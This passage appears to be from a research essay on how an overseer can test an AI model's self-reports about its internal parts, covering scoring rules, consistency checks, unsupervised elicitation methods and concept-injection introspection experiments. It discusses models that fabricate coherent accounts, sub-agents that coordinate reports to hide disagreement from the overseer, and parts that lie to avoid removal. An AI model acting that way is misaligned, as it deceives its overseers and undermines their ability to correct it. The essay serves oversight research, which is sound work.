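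If sub-agents share their rewards, they may coordinate their reports, which is a problem even when the overseer can check the facts. *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four forecasters whose honest estimates are 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Under the Brier score, they earn $3.22 in total if the event happens and $2.42 if it doesn't. If all four report their average, 0.6, they earn $3.36 or $2.56, a gain of 14 cents either way. Sub-agents that cared only about the assistant's total reward would likewise report a consensus, which would hide the disagreement the overseer was asking about.

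It is also unclear how to reward one part separately. Training adjusts weights that the parts share, so a reward for one part's answer may strengthen competing parts or make the network better at writing such answers. A persona can say that it wants points, but nothing guarantees that the points reach it. If a sub-agent is only a term in a logarithmic pool, it may not be something that can receive a reward.

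If a part really wants C, the overseer could presumably reward it with C. But then its answers affect something it cares about, and the scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty. The part has a reason to exaggerate the want if admitting to it brings more C, and to hide it if the overseer is likely to remove any part that admits to it. The reward for honesty would have to outweigh what the part could gain by lying, and the overseer doesn't know how much that is.

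Separately run helpers suit these methods much better. The overseer can build them on different models, keep them from seeing one another's messages and score each one on its own. It can also read a random sample of the logs and reward the helpers based on what it finds, which gives them a reason to be honest even in reports it never checks. But a helper still has no reason to be honest about its goals unless they left some trace in the log.

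## What agreement between reports shows

An overseer who can't reward the truth can still question the assistant more than once and look for contradictions. None of these checks needs a known right answer:

| Check | Example question | What the overseer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Did any part of you favour C?", then "Was everything in you agreed on A?" | A "yes" to the first needs a "no" to the second |
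| Repetition in fresh contexts | "Which option did the outvoted part want?", in 30 new conversations with the same record of the decision | The same answer each time |
| Separate questioning | "What did the part that lost want?", put to two copies of the assistant or two of its personas | The same answer from both |
| Logical and probabilistic coherence | "How likely is it that a part of you wanted C?", then "How likely is it that no part did?" | Probabilities that sum to one |
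| Fit with predictions | "Would you do C if the case for A were slightly weaker?" | A forecast that suits the reported part and matches what the assistant then does |

Psychologists use the first two checks on questionnaires, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adapts them to language models. It warns that repetition is necessary even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. Rounding in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the answers.

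*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that rewording a question may subtly change its meaning, and therefore compares models' consistency with that of people who answered the same variants. The two questions in the first row of the table could have this problem. If the outvoted part wanted B, the assistant should answer "no" to both, and an overseer who expected opposite answers would wrongly judge it inconsistent.

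Checking predictions adds evidence from outside the reports. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compares the preferences models state with the ones their choices reveal when the wording or context of a decision changes.

### What ten passed checks are worth

Suppose the overseer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the assistant is honest and knows its own parts. There is a 0.4 probability that it is a careless confabulator, which makes up an account without keeping track of it, and a 0.1 probability that it is a careful fabricator, which lies and keeps its story straight. The honest assistant and the fabricator each pass a check with probability 0.95, and the confabulator passes with probability 0.6. If the assistant passes ten independent checks, Bayes' rule gives

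$$P(\text{honest}\mid\text{ten passes})=\frac{0.5\times0.95^{10}}{0.5\times0.95^{10}+0.4\times0.6^{10}+0.1\times0.95^{10}}\approx0.83$$

The same calculation gives about 0.007 for confabulation and 0.17 for fabrication.

The ten passes nearly rule out confabulation, but the odds of honesty against careful fabrication stay at 5 to 1, because honest and fabricating assistants pass equally often. Fabrication also becomes more likely than it was at the start, because nearly ruling out confabulation raises the probability of both remaining explanations. More checks of the same kind would hardly help, since the probability of honesty is already 0.828 and they can't raise it above 5/6, or about 0.833. The overseer would learn more from a single check that is harder for a fabricator to pass than for an honest assistant.

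The calculation also assumes that, for each kind of assistant, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing the next. This fails if some confabulators always give the same account. Suppose a quarter of them do and pass 95% of checks, while the rest pass about 48%. Confabulators as a group still pass 60% of the time, so an overseer who studied each check separately would not notice the problem. In the extreme case, all ten checks always have the same result, so ten passes are no more evidence than one. This could happen, for example, if the overseer asks ten questions in one conversation and the assistant repeats its first answer.

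| | Before any check | Ten independent passes | Some confabulators have a stock story | All checks stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Careless confabulator | 0.40 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Careful fabricator | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

There is some evidence that models have a stock story about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* finds that a model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predict its behaviour as well as its answers about itself do. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35 against 0.24 for the model's own answers, though this comparison somewhat favours the other models because an average is less noisy than a single answer. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own behaviour. So if two copies of the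 assistant agree that a part wanted C, they may both be drawing on a common theory of how AI systems behave. As with payment for agreement, the overseer can get a baseline by asking an unrelated model the same question.

### How stable models' reports are

Models' descriptions of themselves are much more stable when measured with whole scales than with single questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured traits such as boldness and deference in repeated, independent conversations, and the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compared answers to single questionnaire items about eight months apart and found a correlation of only 0.56. Answers to duplicate items within one run correlated at 0.53, so the eight-month gap added almost no noise. Whole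 scales are presumably steadier because averaging over many items removes most of this noise. An overseer who asks only one question about one sub-agent doesn't get that benefit.

A stable report can still be wrong, as the gap in the first study's title implies. *Stable Personas* (2026) found a similar gap in long conversations where models played assigned personas. For the most intense personas, the models' self-ratings rose by just 0.2 between turn 6 and turn 18, while observer ratings of how strongly the models expressed those personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0, depending on the prompt format. A model may therefore keep reporting a persona that has become much less visible in its writing.

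Reports about inner experience seem to vary more than other answers. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, asked a Gemini model twelve questions, 30 times each, in fresh conversations. They reduced each answer to a short claim and measured how much the claims differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means all 30 were alike. The average was 0.34 for questions about the model's own experience, 0.19 for open philosophical questions such as free will, and 0.11 for questions with a checkable answer. But only the questions about experience followed a prompt telling the model to attend to its own processing, which may explain some of the difference. The measure also can't reliably distinguish a changed answer from a reworded one.

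The way the overseer frames a question can also change what an agent reports. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a change of framing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's self-reports by 1.48 on average, compared with no change in the control condition. GPT-5.1's fell by 0.38, compared with 0.08 in the control.

Asking a model about its state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes to track four states, including interest and wellbeing, in eight open models, and asked the models to rate those states from 0 to 9. The ratings followed the probe readings taken after the question much more closely than those taken before it. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the readings by just as much. The answers to ten repetitions of a question could therefore agree because the question puts the model into a similar state each time,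 whatever state it was in before.

### Using coherence to extract answers

Some researchers use coherence to find the answers in the first place. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that a model's internal representation of truth should obey logic even when its statements are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves don't dominate, and trains a probe on what remains. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, training minimises the average of

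$$\bigl(p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Training the probe requires no correct answers, but the formula doesn't identify which of the probe's two groups is the true one. Rewards for agreement have the same problem, because reporters who all reverse every answer still agree with each other.

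Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by filling the prompt with wrong answers. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model's activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This made the method look promising for systems whose outputs differ from what they represent internally.

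Farquhar, Varma and colleagues then proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the formula isn't specific to knowledge. A probe can satisfy it using any property that divides the questions in two, such as whether a question has an odd number of letters. The probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question with an odd number of letters, and do the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the formula would then be exactly zero, the best possible score, even though the probabilities depend only on the letter count.

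Their experiments suggest that the probe finds whatever is most prominent in the activations. When they ended each prompt about a film review with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When they included the opinion of a character called Alice in the prompt, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler test, they stated in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes then predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, even though she had expressed no opinion on those texts.

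Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search agrees with a simpler method that ignores consistency more often than two independent methods would. An overseer who treated the two as separate confirmations would make the mistake shown in the right-hand columns of the table above. Better consistency tests may not isolate the model's own beliefs, because a simulated character's beliefs can be just as coherent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before training the probe, but the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge either.

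### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) applies a similar idea to a model's labels instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a set of unlabelled examples $x_i$ and search for the labels $y_i$ that maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

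The sum is high if the model can guess each label from all the others, a property Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled "true". $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the search could score well by labelling everything "true".

The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the finished labels:

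| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from ordinary annotators) | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not tested |

People scored about 60% on the last task, so ICM can bring out abilities that human labellers lack. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with ICM's labels, and on average it matched one trained with human labels.

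Later work suggests that mutual predictability contributes less than it seemed. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to ICM's results with simpler methods, such as removing contradictions from a model's first guesses or feeding its guesses back to it as examples. They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On the task of choosing the better reply, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Part of ICM's success on misconceptions may also come from leaked label information, because the consistency rule for that dataset links answers that have the same correct label. A model that recognises one of them as false can infer that the others are false too.

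### When several stories are coherent

Wen and colleagues also built a task to make ICM fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, and ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. ICM finds only concepts already salient to the model. Anthropic adds that it doesn't work with long inputs, because it has to fit many examples into one prompt. That would be an obstacle with long records of an agent's work.

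The problem is worse when a wrong concept is more salient than the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including contrast-consistent search and a relative of ICM that uses less compute, on political statements. Each statement was true or false and leaned left or right. Even when the prompt was about truth, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed right answer, as about maths. An overseer who asks about the sub-agents of a system that has none might likewise get a confident answer.

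For example, the overseer might collect ten episodes and use ICM to label the claim "a part of the assistant wanted C" as true or false in each. One possible labelling matches the facts, but the facts are irregular, so the model gives each label a probability of only 0.7 based on the others. A second labelling marks the claim true whenever the task description made C sound tempting, and the model gives each of those labels a probability of 0.9. Neither labelling contains a contradiction, so ICM compares the sums of their log-probabilities, which are about −3.6 and −1.1, and selects the second.

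*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind work when the model's prior expectations are close to the process that generated the data. This condition plausibly holds for school maths, but it is doubtful for sub-agents, because a language model's expectations about inner conflict come largely from what people have written about themselves.

Forecasts don't always show which arrangement is the real one either, because choice-equivalent arrangements lead to the same forecasts of the assistant's choices. The overseer could confirm every forecast without learning whether the outvoted part favoured B or C.

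### Honest inconsistency

Contradictions can also mislead the overseer. Suppose the assistant has a cautious persona and an adventurous one, and the overseer asks each, "Did you want C?" The adventurous persona says yes and the cautious one says no. If each answer states what that persona believes, both are honest, and the disagreement is evidence of the conflict the overseer wants to know about.

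Noise can produce the same mixture of answers, but with a different pattern. Here the overseer asks the question 20 times in a context that brings out each persona:

| | "Yes" in the cautious context | "Yes" in the adventurous context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting parts | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 21 of 40 |
| Noise | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 21 of 40 |

The totals are identical for conflicting parts and for noise. Conflicting parts give fairly steady answers within each context but sharply different answers between the two, while noise makes answers vary as much within a context as between contexts. So the overseer has to repeat the question within each context before comparing the two contexts.

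A difference between contexts is still weak evidence of separate parts, because framing alone can change the reports of a system without separate parts. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant also chose C more often in the adventurous context, and if the pattern held in contexts that contain no hint of C. Even then, the context might have created the preference instead of revealing it.

A random pattern of reports does not rule out conflict between sub-agents either. A logarithmic pool may give "yes" a probability of 0.5 in every context, so its reports look like noise even if the sub-agents are stable.

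Honest inconsistency also changes the result of the ten-check calculation, which assumed that an honest assistant passes each check 95% of the time. If its parts conflict and it passes only 60% of the time, ten passes in a row lower the probability of honesty from 0.5 to 0.05 and raise that of careful fabrication to 0.92. An overseer who accepted only perfectly consistent reports would then mostly accept lies. It would be fairer to expect each part to be consistent with itself and let the parts contradict one another, but the overseer would have to know which part is answering. This is easy with separately run helpers but not with personas, because a single answer may draw on several of them.

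## Whether models can detect their own internal states

A model can give consistent reports about an internal state even if those reports don't depend on it. Researchers can test for this dependence directly by putting a known state into the network and asking the model about it. The states they use are much simpler than a sub-agent with its own goal, and most are a single concept or random noise. But a model that can't report these reliably probably can't report its sub-agents reliably either.

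### Four criteria for an introspective report

Grounding, which came up earlier, is one of four criteria that a report must meet before Lindsey counts it as introspective:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something it doesn't know |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to |
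| Internality | The model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output | A model reads its own odd replies and concludes that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as its own before reporting it | Researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love", and it ends the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word |

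The last criterion is the hardest to test. In the "love" example, the stimulated neurons produce the word directly, so the model may not have registered anything about itself before saying it. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought. An urge to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes", so a model that says "yes" must have taken a further step. He treats that answer as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and says that his experiments don't identify the representation itself.

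The assistant's answer about C could fail in the same way as the answer about love. If something in the network made the word "C" more likely, the assistant might begin with the stock phrase "part of me wanted" and complete it with "C".

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
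2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average activations. The result is a vector $v$ for "bread".
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and does so in half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. In the injection trials, add the vector to the activations $h$ at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it, so that they become $h + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.
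5. Compare the answers with those from trials without an injection.

Another model marked the answers. An answer succeeded if it made sense, reported an injected thought, and only then named the right concept. The order matters for internality because a model that has already written "bread" can infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 achieved their 20% success rate when concepts were injected about two-thirds of the way through the network. Weak injections often went unnoticed. Sometimes the model denied noticing anything while the concept appeared in its denial, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections overwhelmed the model. After one for "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust.

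The publicly released Claude models never falsely claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals made many such claims. Models with no training beyond predicting text could not tell injection trials from the others. Apart from Opus 4 and 4.1, more capable models weren't clearly better at the task.

Injecting a concept vector might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the models didn't say "yes" more often. He also tried a prompt that let Opus 4.1 talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

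Explaining the set-up to the model helped a good deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. The need for an explanation is a problem for an overseer, who can't easily tell a model what kind of sub-agent to look for without suggesting the answer.

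Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the overseer's question about C, because it concerns something the model has apparently already done. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations that preceded the word, the model said it had meant to write it. So the model seems to consult its earlier activations to decide whether it meant to say something. That is encouraging, but it also means an experimenter can fool the model into claiming an intention by planting it in those activations.

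### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. Their rates leave out garbled and off-topic replies and vary with the layer of the injection:

| | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
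| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models fell back on common, concrete and pleasant words. If they had partial access to the content of an injection, one would expect their wrong guesses to resemble the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect only that something is unusual. On this view, they sometimes name the right concept because the injection also makes that word more likely.

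Two further experiments support this. The model normally acknowledges its instructions with "Ok." before the question. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced that reply with the concept's name, such as "Bread.", both models improved more at naming the concept than at noticing the injection. Qwen's largest gains were 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in noticing. In the second experiment, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, and correct naming fell sharply.

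The injections also made Qwen agree with things that weren't true. With one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time to an absurd question about injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the real question more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detected something. But with injections at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

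The assistant's answer about C could have the same fault. It might detect that something unusual happened during the decision, then name C because C is the most natural guess.

Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections as such, because in Lindsey's experiment "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Four open-weight models often mistook these prompts for injections, including two that had reproduced Lindsey's result well, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B.

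The models did no better when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly reported an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed this test might not be monitoring itself, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size could also detect many injections.

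*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, detection counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, the change doesn't influence the report through the model's earlier output, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

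This is partly a dispute about the word "introspection", but the distinction matters to the overseer either way. If the assistant can't distinguish influences inside the network from those in its instructions, it may report that an internal part wanted C when the task description only made C sound attractive.

### How a detection becomes a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens inside Gemma 3 27B after an injection. Certain features in later layers, called gates, make the model answer "No" by default. Soon after the injection, other features respond to the change and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different suppressing features, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on separate, later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding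 that a model can notice an injection without correctly naming the concept.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction in the activations that makes the model output "yes". If it did, a vector and its opposite could never both trigger a detection. They built vectors from pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often, and in 23.3% of the pairs, both the vector and its opposite triggered a detection. A single direction explains a substantial part of the differences between concepts, but not all.

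Gemma seems to detect more than it reports. Its later training taught it to refuse some requests and probably also to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, it reported 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training one extra vector into the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false claims. Lederman and Mahowald also found traces of detection in trials where their models' answer was "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection.

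An overseer could use Gemma's rates to estimate the probability of an injection from a single answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has injected a concept. If the ordinary model says "no", the probability falls only to 47%, because the model says "no" to most injections. A "no" from the model with its refusal direction removed lowers the probability to 28%, and a "yes" raises it to 90%. But if only one model in a hundred has an injection, a "yes" from this altered model raises the probability from 1% to just 8%, because most "yes" answers would be false alarms.

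The role a model plays also affects how reliable its reports are. Gemma was most reliable in its usual role as an assistant. When Macar and colleagues presented the exchange as a conversation between two characters, Alice and Bob, or as a story about an AI, it began to report injections that hadn't happened. An overseer who asks a model to speak as one of its own parts may therefore get more false reports.

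Zou and colleagues studied a task that a program can score without a judge. The model sees ten labelled words, and the experimenters either inject a concept at one of them or change nothing. The model must give that word's label or answer "none", and only its first token counts, so it can't draw on anything it has already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the results were:

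| Model | Right position after an injection | Right "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The results vary a lot around the averages. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. Zou and colleagues chose the 300 concepts that the models had located best in a separate calibration round, so the models would presumably do worse on ordinary concepts.

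A set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. The experimenters could suppress a report by giving the middle-layer heads the outputs they have when there is no injection, even while the later heads still carried the location. When they redirected the later heads' attention to a different word, the model often named that word instead. A network can therefore contain the right information and still produce a wrong report or none.

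### Results from chance to near perfect

Emilio Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to detect their own internal states. Ferrara intervened while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions. Qwen gave the same answer after real and sham interventions. He also tested random changes and showed the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model.

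The study contains over 78,000 measurements. In its largest set of paired trials, the models' reports separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The data rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points. Even the tiny advantage observed would change sign under a reasonable alternative to Ferrara's treatment of unreadable answers.

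The networks contained information about the changes. A probe at the altered layer recognised them with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B, and probes in later layers made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes. It judged 100 altered and 100 unaltered trials correctly, although the alterations were new to it, so his test can detect this ability when a model has it. The untrained models seem unable to use the information when they answer.

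Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them, either with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, or by adding random noise. All eight models identified the disturbed sentence with around 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100% at some strength of disturbance.

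Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether models pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question is. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answered more than 95% of the unrelated questions correctly.

They also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths in the range, most models said "yes" to at least 66% of dropout trials and 95.9% of noise trials.

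Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, could to some degree distinguish dropout from noise without being shown examples, and their accuracy rose with the strength of the disturbance. The same happened when the answer labels were "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". This is some evidence against the view that models detect only that something is unusual.

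But finding a disturbance may be easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and compared the model's answers with a probe's. OLMo's developers published versions of the model from throughout its training, so Rubin and colleagues could follow both over time:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
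|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before any training, the probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. In another test, with untrained networks and no question in the prompt, a probe reading activations 256 tokens after the list of sentences still performed above chance. The architecture alone carries traces of an alteration forward, so a model that learns to report the location may only be detecting an obvious trace, which wouldn't give it access to the rest of its computation.

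### Why the experiments disagree

The results look much less contradictory when one compares what each experiment asked:

| Source | What the experimenters changed | What the model had to say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | One concept at one layer | Whether there was a thought, and what it was | About 20% for the best models |
| Singh and colleagues | Activations or the prompt | Which of the two, or neither | Failure to separate them |
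| Ferrara | Mostly one layer, with no concept to name | Whether anything had changed | Chance |
| Zou and colleagues | One concept at one of ten words | Which word, or none | 44% to 66% for position |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | All layers for a whole sentence | Which of two sentences | About 80% to 100% |
| Rubin and colleagues | One layer for a whole sentence, by four times the usual activation size | Which of nine sentences | Up to 89.6% |

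Differences in model size explain part of the conflict. Lederman and Mahowald's models had hundreds of billions of parameters, whereas Ferrara's largest had 15 billion. But size can't explain all of it, because Llama-3.1-8B failed to beat the shams in Ferrara's study yet located injections far better than chance in Zou's.

The choice of task seems to matter more. In a yes-or-no test, a model that is reluctant to say "yes" can fail even if it has detected the change. Asking which sentence changed avoids this problem because every possible answer implies a change. It also gives the model an unchanged sentence for comparison.

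The place and size of the change matter too. When Rubin and colleagues altered OLMo's activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0, its accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%. Models easily found Fornasiere's random noise when it affected a whole sentence at every layer, but Zou's models located random vectors at a single word less often than chance. So a model that fails to report one kind of change may still be able to report others.

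The experimental results also seem to conflict on when the ability appears. Macar and colleagues found that OLMo could distinguish trials with an injection from those without one only after preference training, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better. Fornasiere and Rubin found that OLMo could already locate disturbances before this stage. Both findings can be right if early training lets the model use the information and preference training teaches it when to say "yes". In line with this, Fornasiere and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo more reluctant to say "yes" but no less sensitive to disturbances.

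Singh's experiment used a stricter control than the others, which mostly test whether models can tell a changed state from an ordinary one. A general sense that something is odd may be enough to pass those tests. An overseer needs an assistant that passes the stricter test, because either a tempting prompt or a sub-agent could pull it towards C.

### Reporting states that occur naturally

These experiments introduce something foreign, whereas a sub-agent would be part of the assistant's normal computation. Other researchers have asked models about activations that arise on their own. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a pattern in a model's activations. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model labeled them well, so it seemed to know something about its own activations.

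Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that the model had probably worked out the labels from the sentences. A classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted many of the labels as well as the model did. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

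Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs. They gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked the models how strongly their own knowledge held up against these statements. Llama-3-70B correctly classified the strength of its own knowledge into one of three classes 46% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B did so 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

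In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) looks for questions whose answers are much harder to guess. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are. Geiping's version for language models is a trained ability to report internal facts that anyone with access to the network can verify. The fact must exist whether or not the model reports it, it must not be visible in the text, and the report must change when the fact does.

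In one test, a mixture-of-experts model is asked which expert in its layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The layer has 256 experts, so a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The model's training labels should come from its current activations, because training changes the network and older labels may no longer be true. Outdated labels would encourage the model to guess from the text instead. Geiping reports that models can learn a range of such skills without losing other abilities.

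He also asks the model for its strongest prediction apart from the token that actually came next. An assistant with this skill could truthfully report that C was its second choice, and the overseer could check the answer against the network's probabilities. But C can come second even if no part of the assistant wanted it.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Li and colleagues, who take their training answers from interpretability tools, train models to answer three kinds of question about a network's workings:

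- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- How would the output change if activations from a different input replaced the ones at a certain place?
- How would the answer change if some words disappeared from the prompt?

For questions about features, the experimenters insert the feature's vector into the explaining model's input, as if it were a word.

They hypothesized that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it. To test this, they trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores below shows how closely the models' descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. The second shows how well their descriptions of whole activations predicted where similar activations would occur. Both are scored out of 100.

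| Explaining model | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after matching its activations to the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself much better than Qwen or the larger Llama explained it, so general ability can't account for its advantage. Copying the description of the most similar known feature scored only 58.5, and the self-explaining model could match that score with 0.8% of the training data.

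Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to architecture, because a model already computes with vectors of its own kind, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. The table gives this view considerable support. Matching the larger Llama's activations to the smaller model's before training closed most of the gap on features and over half on whole activations. Close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B also explained it about as well as it explained itself, much as Song and colleagues found with nearly identical models. Li and colleagues themselves report that models explain a network better the more similar they are to it.

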